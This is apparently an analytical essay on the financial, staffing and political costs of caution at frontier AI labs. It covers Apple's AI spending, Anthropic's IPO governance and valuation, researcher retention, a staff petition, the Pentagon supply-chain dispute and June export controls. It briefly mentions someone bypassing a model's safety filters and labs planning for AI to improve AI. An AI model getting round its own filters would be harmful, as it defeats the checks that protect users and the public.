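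Apple filled the gap with a competitor's model, announcing a multi-year agreement with Google in January 2026 to base its next models on Gemini. Bloomberg had reported in November that Apple would pay about $1 billion a year, which is about 0.25% of its revenue. If the figure is right, Apple got access to a frontier model for about one-eightieth of the extra capital spending it had avoided.

Investors seemed to penalize Apple for a while. Its shares lost 18% in the first half of 2025, while the S&P 500 rose about 5%. They recovered to finish the year up 9%, compared with 16% for the index and 65% for Alphabet. Apple passed $4 trillion in market value in October 2025, but Alphabet overtook it the following January.

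It's hard to say how much of the gap AI explains. Apple makes most of its devices in Asia, so American tariffs hurt it more than they hurt Alphabet in the first half of the year, and strong iPhone sales helped it in the second. The lawsuit was about a broken promise, and a company can break a promise at any level of spending. If AI explained Apple's whole shortfall of seven percentage points against the index, that would have cost shareholders about $260 billion, roughly three times what Apple saved by spending less than Alphabet that year. That is an upper estimate for one year, and Apple's low spending would look much better after a crash in AI stocks.

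Few frontier labs could copy Apple, because a company whose only product is a model can't hedge by licensing one from Google. Apple already had more than two billion devices in use and didn't need the best model to keep selling them. Its approach also depends on another company continuing to build good models and license them at a reasonable price.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic is a better test of how investors treat a lab that says it will sometimes put safety before profit. In June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* predicted that some investors might discount the shares because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) says shareholders generally dislike that legal form because it gives the board more power at their expense. Before the October prospectus came out, PitchBook gave Anthropic 8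 for governance but thought the filing could lower the score to as little as 5.5 or raise it to at most 8.5, the widest range on its scorecard.

Anthropic's directors must weigh the public interest, but the company's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* points out that its legal form doesn't make them directly accountable to the public. Anthropic set up the trust to try to fix this. The trust has seats for five trustees and holds a single share, which lets them choose directors but gives them no financial stake in the company. The four trustees in October included Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman.

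The board has seven seats. The trust elects three directors, and ordinary shareholders and the founders elect another three. Ortutay reports that the trust nominates the seventh, but a board committee that the founders will probably control has to approve the nominee. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told her that the trust cannot determine everyday decisions and might be unable to remove a majority of the directors.

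The seven founders jointly hold one special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the three directors that the trust doesn't choose. They keep those votes even if they give away nearly all their other shares. According to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the special share disappears only after the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders remaining in it for 90 days. Anthropic told buyers of its ordinary shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote.

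Outside investors seem to have lost some influence. In June, Fortune (2026) described a Harvard law paper that found a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the trust. Mowshowitz concluded from the October filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If Anthropic withholds another model, public shareholders who object can complain or sell their shares, but they can't replace the people who made the decision.

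Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety because the company was trying to claim a grand mission while sounding as normal as possible. The filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and it treats most problems of controlling AI as ordinary engineering.

This is consistent with the filing's many warnings, which fill about 94 pages by Nolan's count and include one that there may be no insurer able to cover an AI catastrophe. A warning protects the company if shareholders sue after something goes wrong, whereas a promise to give up revenue for safety leads them to expect less profit. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, makes the related complaint that Anthropic described harms as potential costs to itself and left out many costs to other people.

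Mowshowitz worries more about AI than most investors do, and he may be quick to notice soft language. His most useful observation is that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company regardless of what its rivals did, but would accept the other proposals for pacing frontier development only if the whole industry did. Anthropic also planned to have AI improve AI, so it was offering buyers a company that mostly follows the consensus but has reserved the right to depart from it.

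If Anthropic did tone down its commitment to safety, its managers probably feared that investors would penalize the company, whether or not investors would have done so. Lawyers would also have advised against vague promises that shareholders could later sue over.

### The offering at $83

Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each in its initial public offering, above the $70 to $78 range it had marketed, according to *Anthropic Just Finished Its First Day as a Public Company* (Phillips, 2026). The $81.3 billion offering was the largest ever and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion.

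| 2026 | Share price |
|---|---|
| Offering | $83.00 |
| First trade, November 19 | $111.50 |
| Close, November 19 | $97.17 |
| Early trading, November 24 | $82.78 |
| Low that week | $73.85 |
| Close, November 30 | $106.45 |
| Highest price by December 4 | $123.20 |

Anthropic's first day of trading went well even though American share indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Tully (2026), in *Anthropic just set an IPO record nobody's bragging about*, compared the sale with SpaceX's in June. SpaceX has no public benefit status or safety trust, but its bankers charged almost the same fee, 0.666% of the proceeds against Anthropic's 0.676%. SpaceX's shares rose 19.2% on the first day and Anthropic's rose 17.1%.

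Bankers often price shares low when they are unsure of demand, so a much bigger first-day rise for Anthropic might have meant that its governance had worried them. There was no sign of that. But the first-day rise measures only the difference between what the first buyers paid and what later buyers paid, so the comparison doesn't show whether the price still included a discount at the end of the day.

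Anthropic's shares fell below their $83 IPO price five days after they began trading. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*, reports several explanations from analysts and the press: a wider fall in technology shares, an IPO price that was too high, and the risk that slower data center construction would hold Anthropic back. None of these was about excessive caution. The last suggests that at least some analysts would worry if Anthropic had less compute.

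On its first day of trading, Anthropic was worth less than the $2 trillion people had once expected. But Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*, points out that the timing was terrible. Nvidia's chief executive had resigned in a scandal the week before, and lawmakers who had campaigned against data centers were about to take control of Congress.

Anthropic's shares had recovered by the end of November, closing at $106.45 after a low of $73.85, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (Terrats, 2026) reports that they later reached $123.20. Terrats, whose company builds on Claude, also notes that 11 of the 15 largest American offerings since 2006 were below their initial price a year later. A fall by November 2027 would therefore be weak evidence that investors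 had turned against Anthropic's mission.

### Whether growth hid a penalty

A company can sell its shares at a record price and still get less for them than it would have without its caution. According to Terrats, the number of Anthropic customers spending at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to more than 11,900 in 12 months. Investors eager to share in that growth might have accepted a structure they disliked but paid somewhat less because of it.

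One way to look for a hidden discount is to compare what investors paid per dollar of annualized revenue at Anthropic and OpenAI. The spring valuations come from *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches.

| 2026 | Company value | Annualized revenue | Value per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | $380 billion | $14 billion | $27 |
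| Anthropic, late May | $965 billion | $47 billion | $21 |
| OpenAI, late May | $852 billion | At most about $37 billion | At least $23 |
| Anthropic, offering in November | $1.5 trillion | $68 billion | $22 |

The OpenAI revenue figure is the rough estimate for August, so its revenue in May was presumably lower and its ratio of valuation to revenue higher. At OpenAI's ratio of 23, Anthropic would have been worth about $1.08 trillion in May, so investors paid at least 11% less per dollar of revenue for Anthropic, although its faster growth might have been expected to raise the price.

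This could be a penalty for caution, but the timing of the figures makes it impossible to tell. Investors negotiate a price weeks before a round closes, and Anthropic's annualized revenue was only about $30 billion in early April. Based on that figure, investors paid $32 per dollar of revenue, well above OpenAI's ratio. They may also have valued OpenAI's larger stock of compute for research. In that case, part of any discount would reflect the harm they expected from Anthropic's smaller compute order rather than a penalty for dissent.

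Anthropic's spring funding round rules out a severe penalty from investors. The company announced on May 28 that it had raised $65 billion, seven weeks after it said it would withhold Mythos and while it was still rationing its other models. The amount raised exceeded Anthropic's annualized revenue.

A modest penalty would be very hard to detect in the share price. A 10% discount on $1.5 trillion is $150 billion, but that is small next to the shares' rise of two-thirds from their low to their high in less than two weeks.

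Studies of founder control don't settle the question either. Lichtenberg cites data compiled by Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, on technology companies that went public after 1980. Those with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over the next three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Investors in founder-controlled companies therefore did well, but their high returns could mean that they had demanded a discount at the start, or that only the most promising companies can sell shares without giving buyers a real vote.

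Anthropic's share price will be more informative the next time the company gives up money for safety. Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell, told Ortutay that the real test comes when the public benefit becomes costly. If Anthropic withheld a finished model on a day without other important news, the fall in its shares relative to its rivals' would roughly measure the cost. Part of that fall would reflect lost sales, so an analyst would have to subtract that part before calling the rest a penalty.

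### Votes and money

Founder control protects a chief executive's job, but it doesn't fund the company. Zuckerberg had a majority of Meta's votes in 2022 and could have ignored the shareholders who wanted him to spend less, but he cut spending anyway. After the 11% fall in Meta's share price in October 2025, he raised spending again, and three months later investors rewarded him. A founder with votes and profits can wait for investors to change their minds, whether he is spending more or less than they like. Cook had profits but not voting control, so Apple's board could have removed him if the company's bad first half of 2025 had stretched into several bad years.

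Anthropic's founders have enough votes to refuse a change of course, and for now the company has enough money to support that choice. Before the offering, it had nearly twice as much on hand as it owed under its compute contracts over the following year. Even with no new investors and a sharp fall in revenue, it could probably keep going for a year. After that, the founders could still refuse to change course, but investors could decline to buy more shares.

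Even very rich companies may need investors if they spend heavily enough on the consensus view. Axios reported in June that Google planned to raise $80 billion for its AI buildout. Google's founders control the shareholder vote, so nobody could make them spend the money differently, but investors could have asked for better terms.

OpenAI is in a weaker position. Altman lacks voting control, and the company was due to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, while its annualized revenue in August was around $37 billion. That leaves at least $13 billion for investors to cover, before salaries. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation could back a cautious decision, but one critic of the company's structure told Fortune that OpenAI might ask state attorneys general to loosen the agreement protecting that structure if it kept the company from getting a good price for its shares.

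A lab that is short of money can buy less compute without asking investors to support its caution, but it needs their patience to hold back a product. If OpenAI bought a third less compute and kept its customers, it would spend $33 billion and would no longer need investors to help pay for it. If it instead withheld a model that would have brought in $5 billion, the gap investors would have to cover would grow from $13 billion to $18 billion.

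Tech Trenches suspects that this kind of investor pressure has already changed Anthropic. It notes that the company kept a binding safety commitment while its valuation rose from $4 billion to $183 billion by September 2025, then dropped the commitment at $380 billion. The timing is suggestive, but Anthropic's valuation was rising so fast that any change it made in 2026 would have coincided with a record valuation. Stronger competitors could also have led it to the same decision without pressure from investors.

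Some private investors are willing to fund labs that depart from the consensus. Safe Superintelligence has raised more than $7 billion and AMI Labs just over $1 billion, with almost nothing to sell. But everything Safe Superintelligence has raised would cover less than two months of OpenAI's planned compute spending. These investors also chose a dissenting lab from the start, while a frontier lab that changed course would have to persuade shareholders who had invested in a different plan.

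## Effects on hiring and keeping researchers

A lab that hedges can lose researchers even if its investors tolerate the hedge. Many researchers own shares in their lab, so they have the same financial worries as its investors, and rivals regularly offer them jobs.

### How a hedge can cost a lab staff

Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and if a lab orders less compute, most of the cut may fall on research. Suppose a lab had planned to split 100 units of compute equally between customers and research, but orders only 67. If it still serves every customer, research gets 17 units instead of 50, so cutting the order by a third takes away about two-thirds of each researcher's compute.

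Compute is already drawing professors out of American universities, according to 张's *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*, which relays reporting by The Information. Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, expects most colleagues who took leave to work at AI labs to stay, because they would find it hard to go back to working with poorly equipped graduate students. A lab that buys less compute can keep its researchers well equipped by hiring fewer of them. Safe Superintelligence has raised roughly $140 million for each of its 50 or so employees.

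Caution can also reduce what a researcher expects to earn from shares. In Gan's model, halving research lowered a lab's expected value by about 11%, not counting its better odds of survival. A researcher with $10 million of shares would lose $1.1 million. To compensate 500 such researchers, the lab would have to grant them another $550 million of shares.

Some hedges take away the most interesting work. An engineer who joined a lab to run its largest training jobs has less to do while those jobs are on hold. Withholding a finished model is easier on staff, because they can still use it, as Anthropic's employees did with Mythos.

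Researchers also want to be at the lab that wins, partly for the status. In June 2026, two researchers left Google DeepMind within 48 hours. Noam Shazeer, who co-led work on its Gemini models, went to OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper went to Anthropic. Fortune (2026) called both departures shocking for what they might indicate about DeepMind's prospects in the race. Colleagues may conclude that DeepMind is less likely to win and start looking for other jobs, much as firms in an information cascade copy the firms before them.

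### Apple, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines

Apple spent little on AI data centers, and in July 2025 it lost Ruoming Pang, the head of its foundation models team, to Meta. Several of his colleagues followed. Apple had been considering another company's models for Siri, which gave its own model builders a reason to worry about their future. But Meta reportedly offered Pang more than $200 million over several years, which would have tempted researchers at almost any lab. More than 400 former Apple employees now work at OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). OpenAI also wants hardware engineers for the devices it is developing, so some of these moves may have had little to do with Apple's AI strategy.

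Daniel Gross, the chief executive of Safe Superintelligence, also left for Meta in mid-2025, after his co-founder Sutskever refused to sell the company to Meta. Gross left a lab with no product for one spending tens of billions of dollars on data centers. This looks like a move from a lab that dissented from the consensus to one that followed it, though he spoke warmly of Safe Superintelligence's prospects when he left. Sutskever took over as chief executive, and a year later the company persuaded Nvidia to invest.

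Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, launched Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025. The lab has since lost four co-founders. Andrew Tulloch went to Meta in October 2025, according to Keenable's *Frontier AI talent movement* (2026), a machine-compiled list of researchers' moves. Barret Zoph and Luke Metz went to OpenAI in January 2026. Lilian Weng left in July, saying that being a co-founder was taking a toll on her health. According to Axios, The Information reported days later that she was rejoining OpenAI to work on AI that improves AI.

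Thinking Machines had far less compute than the leading labs, but it hadn't slowed down out of caution. Its departures also may not reveal much about the company. Keenable's *Frontier AI Researcher Moves Since 2025* (2026) lists Zoph and Metz as also leaving OpenAI by August, one for DeepMind and the other for Meta.

### People who join for the caution

Caution can also attract staff. Jan Leike led OpenAI's team for controlling AI much smarter than people until May 2024, when he resigned and joined Anthropic. He wrote that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products", according to Machine Brief. He also complained that his team had struggled to get compute, less than a year after OpenAI publicly promised the team a fifth of the compute it had secured.

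John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, followed Leike to Anthropic in August 2024. He wanted to concentrate on alignment, the work of making AI do what people intend, but said that OpenAI had supported that research. He left Anthropic after about six months and is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines. His moves are therefore weaker evidence than Leike's that a lab's caution affects where researchers choose to work.

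Anthropic attracted more people in early 2026, when the US government blacklisted it in a dispute over military use of its models. Meyer reports in *Mission as Management* that OpenAI's robotics lead resigned over her company's own deal with the Pentagon, and that a senior OpenAI researcher announced he was moving to Anthropic.

Some of Anthropic's staff seem to have turned down higher pay. When Meta was making very large offers in 2025, Amodei refused to match them because he thought it would be unfair to equally talented engineers whom Meta hadn't approached. He said employees were staying anyway, according to the news digest OODAloop.

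Anthropic's staff may have been willing to earn less for the mission, but most have not had to. The company's valuation rose quickly, from $183 billion in September 2025 to about $1.5 trillion at its public offering, so $1 million of shares would have become roughly $8 million, less some dilution. Ordinary pay is also high. Personnel expenses were $3.152 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Even if Anthropic had employed 5,000 people throughout, that would be over $1.2 million a year for each.

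Amodei now has the opposite worry, that new recruits are coming for the money. Anthropic's culture interview includes a question about putting the mission above the future share price, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), though candidates can easily rehearse an answer. Amodei told Patel in February that he spent "a third, maybe 40%" of his time on the company's culture, Fortune reported.

A lab that recruits people on the strength of its caution also makes that caution harder to abandon later, because those people may leave if they think there is too little of it. Jacob Coxon joined Anthropic in 2026 for its safety reputation and then resigned. The State of AI reports that he called the safety work there sincere but hard to protect while competitors kept advancing.

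### Retention and flows between labs

*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports the most recent figures, which come from Zeki Data, a British company that used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten AI companies. The investment firm SignalFire (2025) used LinkedIn profiles to measure how many employees stayed for at least two years.

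| | Stayed two years (SignalFire) | Hires per departure (Zeki) | Annual growth in researchers and engineers since 2022 (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 in 2025 | 152% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2 in the third quarter of 2026 | 27% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 in 2025 | 97% |
| Meta | 64% (whole company) | 3 in 2025 | Not reported |

The retention figures cover people hired between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, so the two-year period measured for each person ended before Meta's hiring spree in the summer of 2025. Anthropic's lead over DeepMind was only two percentage points. Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic's rivals were using strict noncompete clauses, which may also have kept some people from leaving.

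Zeki's ratios have a different problem, which is that a fast-growing lab makes many hires per departure even if its staff are no happier. If a lab grows by a fraction g in a year, and departures equal a fraction d of its original staff, its ratio is

(g + d) / d

If two labs each lose 10% of their staff, but one grows by 152% and the other by 27%, the first makes about 16 hires per departure and the second fewer than 4. Differences in growth could therefore account for most of the gap in this ratio between Anthropic and DeepMind.

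It can't account for the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI. Given their ratios and growth rates, the formula implies that Anthropic lost about 7% of its researchers and engineers in 2025 and OpenAI about 21%. These estimates are rough because the growth rates are averages over several years, but they fit SignalFire's finding that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. The ratio for DeepMind was nearly 11 to 1, although SignalFire expected some movement from a large, long-established lab to a fashionable startup.

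In the year to August 2026, 25% of the people who left DeepMind went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Meta isn't particularly known for caution, so safety can't be the main reason for all these moves. Current and former DeepMind staff told Nolan about rivals' cash offers, the appeal of shares in companies about to go public, low morale and frustration over Google's place in the AI race.

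DeepMind also lost some people by following the consensus more closely. It had attracted many scientists with the promise of open-ended research, then moved staff onto Gemini and made it harder to publish. One former engineer complained that people who thought they were joining a research lab "were asked to build products for Google". David Silver, who led the work on the Go program AlphaGo, left to start Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in its first round. A lab that continues some long-term research as a hedge may find it easier to keep people like Silver.

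Meta showed that a lab can recruit well while it is behind, at least for a time. Of the 41 moves in Keenable's list, 24 were to Meta, most of them in June and July 2025, soon after its Llama 4 models had disappointed developers. The count is unreliable, since Keenable's other lists contain 25 and 43 moves for much the same period. But Keenable's *Meta raided OpenAI in mid-2025, then Anthropic drained Google DeepMind* (2026) shows the same burst of hiring. Several of Meta's prized recruits soon left, some for OpenAI.

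### What staff signed in July

The summer petition "Pacing the Frontier", which asked for a way to slow AI down, gives some idea of what staff at each lab think. A copy of the list that GitHub user akrolsmir saved on July 28 (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026) has 1,134 signatories. Anthropic employed 533 of them, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. The total had reached 1,324 by August 2, according to Willison.

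These counts are misleading by themselves because the labs differ so much in size. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on September 30 and somewhat fewer in July, so between 10% and 12% of its staff had signed. OpenAI's share was probably lower, since matching Anthropic's would require a staff of only about 3,000 and OpenAI probably had considerably more. Google has more than 165,000 employees, according to Mentat's *The first frontier lab files* (2026), so about 0.1% of them signed, but most of them do not work on frontier models. If DeepMind has 6,000 staff, a round number for illustration, and all 191 signatories work there, the share is about 3%.

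Even the comparison between Anthropic and OpenAI partly reflects how easy it was to sign. Amodei signed the letter, as did OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer. Mowshowitz noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that both companies endorsed it, and Axios reported that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language. Still, 267 signatories, nearly a quarter of the total, kept their names private.

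The comments some signatories left suggest that many would not support their own lab slowing down alone, so a chief executive would be wrong to treat the list as a promise of loyalty during a unilateral pause. An OpenAI roboticist wrote that the United States should avoid slowing down while competitors kept advancing. An Anthropic engineer wrote, "We can't do this unless everyone does." Another signatory thought the current pace was not yet dangerous but wanted the option to slow down.

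Leaders of labs that follow the consensus can also worry about speed. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer, according to Axios. Researchers can hold this view at OpenAI as well as at Anthropic, which probably limits how many people a cautious lab can attract with its views alone.

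### Caution or looking likely to lose

Researchers seem to leave or avoid a lab mainly when it looks likely to lose. DeepMind lost people while it was racing to catch up, and Apple lost them when its models were weak. Anthropic bought less compute than its forecast justified, withheld Mythos and paused some training, yet it was the most popular destination for people leaving DeepMind.

Researchers may have overlooked Anthropic's caution because the company was succeeding. The best evidence against this is that engineers already strongly preferred Anthropic to OpenAI by May 2025, when OpenAI had much more revenue. This suggests that Anthropic's mission or its treatment of staff attracted them. But they may also have preferred it because programmers already liked Claude and shares in a smaller company had more room to grow.

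A long unilateral slowdown would be a much harder test of a lab's ability to keep researchers, because caution would make the lab look likely to lose. None of the leading labs has tried one. If Anthropic had to raise pay by 20% to keep its staff, the raise would cost about $1.3 billion a year at the first half's rate, or 4% of revenue. That is similar to the extra $1–2 billion it probably paid for short-term compute in the third quarter alone.

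Higher pay might not be enough to keep people who want to work on the best model. They would probably leave first, along with those who joined for the equity, while staff who shared the lab's fears would stay. The lab would then find it easier to remain cautious but harder to catch up if it changed its mind.

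## Political and reputational penalties

Governments can ban a lab's products, investigate it or refuse visas to its employees, which investors and staff can't do. Critics can also damage its reputation with customers. Anthropic has had trouble with both governments and critics, though its caution was often only part of the reason.

### Hype, doomerism and regulatory capture

Some critics accuse cautious labs of exaggerating the danger of their models to make them sound powerful. Others call the labs "doomers" who scare people with disasters that won't happen. The most serious charge is regulatory capture, in which a company seeks rules that suit it and burden its competitors.

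David Sacks, then President Trump's top AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" and regulatory capture in October 2025, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). He blamed the company for state laws that he said were hurting startups. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, had made a similar complaint in 2023 about the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose warnings he thought would lead to rules against models that anyone can download. Both men had interests of their own, since Sacks was a venture capitalist and Meta was giving its models away.

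Amodei replied to Sacks that startups are among Anthropic's most important customers. He added that SB 53, the California safety law Anthropic had supported, exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from its main requirements. If complying with a safety law cost every developer $20 million a year, a startup earning $50 million would spend 40% of its revenue on compliance, while Anthropic would spend only 0.03% of its annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026. A law without an exemption would therefore favor Anthropic over startups. With the exemption, no company covered by the main requirements would spend more than 4% of its revenue.

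Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, complains that Anthropic opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024 and then endorsed the much weaker SB 53. That is slightly unfair, because Anthropic first asked for changes to SB 1047 and later told the governor that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Lansing's complaint is also hard to reconcile with Sacks's. A lab that wanted rules heavy enough to shut out rivals had little reason to ask for lighter ones, although it may have wanted rules it could follow cheaply.

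Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a better case for the charge of regulatory capture. Karpf believes Amodei is sincere, but argues that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, which wants the government to require the testing and auditing that the company already does. He adds that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public." Karpf is right about the incentive, but it doesn't establish the motive, because a lab that adopted a practice for safety would also want its rivals to adopt it.

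In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress in AI capabilities. He wrote that Anthropic had kept warning about AI even when people accused it of hype, doomerism or capture. He also expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to 10 years, which is hard to reconcile with the accusation of doomerism. He thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because researchers could have learned little about controlling stronger models from the weak ones available then. He compared such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

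Amodei changed his view as the models changed, which is a decent reply to the charge of doomerism but a weaker answer to Karpf. Anthropic was ahead when Amodei proposed limits on the pace of progress, and limits can protect a leader from its competitors. But they would also slow Anthropic's plan to use AI to improve AI, so the company could lose from them.

### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic was the first frontier lab to put its models on the US government's classified networks, and it had supplied the military since June 2024. Its contracts prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts.

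Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) reports that Anthropic was willing to loosen its terms, except on mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that fire with no human involvement. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic and three other labs to accept the same wording. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reports an official's claim that one of the three had agreed and the other two were more flexible than Anthropic.

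The dates up to March come mainly from Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the appeals court's opinion.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| February 24 | Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept "all lawful uses" |
| February 26 | Anthropic refused |
| February 27 | Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that it was a supply-chain risk |
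| March 3 | Hegseth made the designation formal |
| March 6 | The Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days |
| August 27 | A federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic |
| September 25 | A federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon |
| October 13 | Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case |

Until then, the government had given this label only to companies from adversary nations, such as China's Huawei, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic at Risk of Huawei-Like Ban After Pentagon Punishment* (2026).

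Hegseth also declared that no company doing business with the military could work with Anthropic. Amodei replied that the designation covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts (*The Pentagon Designated Anthropic as a ‘Supply Chain Risk.’*, 2026). The difference mattered because Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia all supply the military and had all invested in Anthropic (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Anthropic also depends on Amazon for much of its compute, so it might not have survived the ban Hegseth described.

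### What the designation cost

The canceled contract was worth $200 million, according to *Anthropic just sued the Pentagon* (Minevich, 2026). That was the maximum over two years. It averages $100 million a year, or about 0.7% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in February.

Dan Ives, an analyst at the investment firm Wedbush, expected a much bigger loss and predicted that businesses would "put pencils down" on projects with Anthropic, according to *Anthropic’s Pentagon Standoff Threatens IPO Momentum, Wall Street Warns* (2026). Some may have done so, but too few to show up in the totals. Annualized revenue more than tripled between February and late May, Particle News reports. Anthropic was short of compute for most of that time, so another customer could usually replace one who left.

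The danger that Hegseth's broader ban would stand may have been the largest cost while it lasted. Suppose, using invented percentages, that investors in March saw a 5% chance that the ban would stand and halve Anthropic's value. At the company's $380 billion valuation, that risk would have amounted to an expected loss of $9.5 billion, nearly 50 times the value of the lost contract. By late May investors were valuing Anthropic at two and a half times as much as in March, so they can't still have been very worried.

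The Pentagon did follow through on cutting its own use, moving at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other companies' models by mid-June, according to Fortune (2026). In its prospectus, Anthropic still warns of possible "material revenue losses" from the dispute. According to Nolan, it also warns that customers may delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

### Two courts, two answers

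The California judge found that the designation was not a response to a credible threat but retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism of the government's position in the contract talks, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*. CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic* reports that the ruling barred the administration from enforcing measures meant to cut Anthropic off from the federal government.

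Four weeks later, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit appeals court considered a parallel designation under a different law. The majority held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting more regulation of AI. It noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. The two sides had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an overseas operation.

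The law defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that somebody may "sabotage" a product or "otherwise manipulate" it to disrupt its use. A safety restriction that the supplier openly discloses does not fit that definition well. In its petition, Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (reported in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). CCIA, a technology industry association, also thinks the decision leaves other contractors less certain of where they stand (*D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, 2026). If the decision stands, any lab that sells the military a model trained to refuse some tasks could face the same exclusion.

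The panel's ruling in Anthropic's case may not survive. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, wrote on November 20 that the full court would probably rehear the case because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are limited evidence for that prediction.

### Whether caution caused it

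When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, it wanted to keep selling the military its best models with two limits on their use, and was not trying to slow AI down. This was restraint, similar to selling the public a restricted model, but not a hedge against the consensus view of AI progress.

The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said he wanted "the same exact terms" for every lab so that the military would not depend on one supplier, according to Fortune (2026). He also worried that a rogue developer could sabotage a model. These concerns are reasonable for a military buyer, but such a buyer could have simply let the contract end. The military also kept using Claude in its war on Iran after announcing the designation.

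OpenAI's experience suggests that politics made the punishment harsher. It soon reached an agreement with the Pentagon that Fortune describes as similar to Anthropic's. Altman said the agreement ruled out mass domestic surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. But OpenAI had accepted the "all lawful" wording, so the real disagreement may have been over who has the final word on a model's use. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the dispute was as much a political fight as a military one. Anthropic was criticizing the administration's AI policy at the time.

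### The June export controls

On June 12, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the Commerce Department restricted exports of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers to make sure it complied, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). It sent senior technical staff to Washington to argue against the order. Customers regained access to the models on July 1.

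At its average rate for the second quarter, Anthropic earned about $2.4 billion in those 19 days. Customers could still use its older models, so the order cost it only part of that, about $240 million on the same assumptions as the earlier estimate for the Mythos delay.

In this case, the government was more cautious than Anthropic. It issued the order because of what the models could do and because someone had bypassed Fable 5's filters. Anthropic could have avoided this by holding the models back longer, so the order was hardly a penalty for restraint.

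Anthropic's warnings may still have contributed to the restriction. In April it had said publicly that a model of this class could break into every major operating system, which gave officials an argument for restricting the next one. A lab that kept quiet about the danger might have attracted less attention, which is a bad incentive. Hegseth also gloated about having expelled Anthropic from the Pentagon, writing that "every passing day proves why that was the right move."

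OpenAI also faced government pressure. It initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The request was milder than an order, but the model had not yet gone on general sale.

### The Federal Trade Commission

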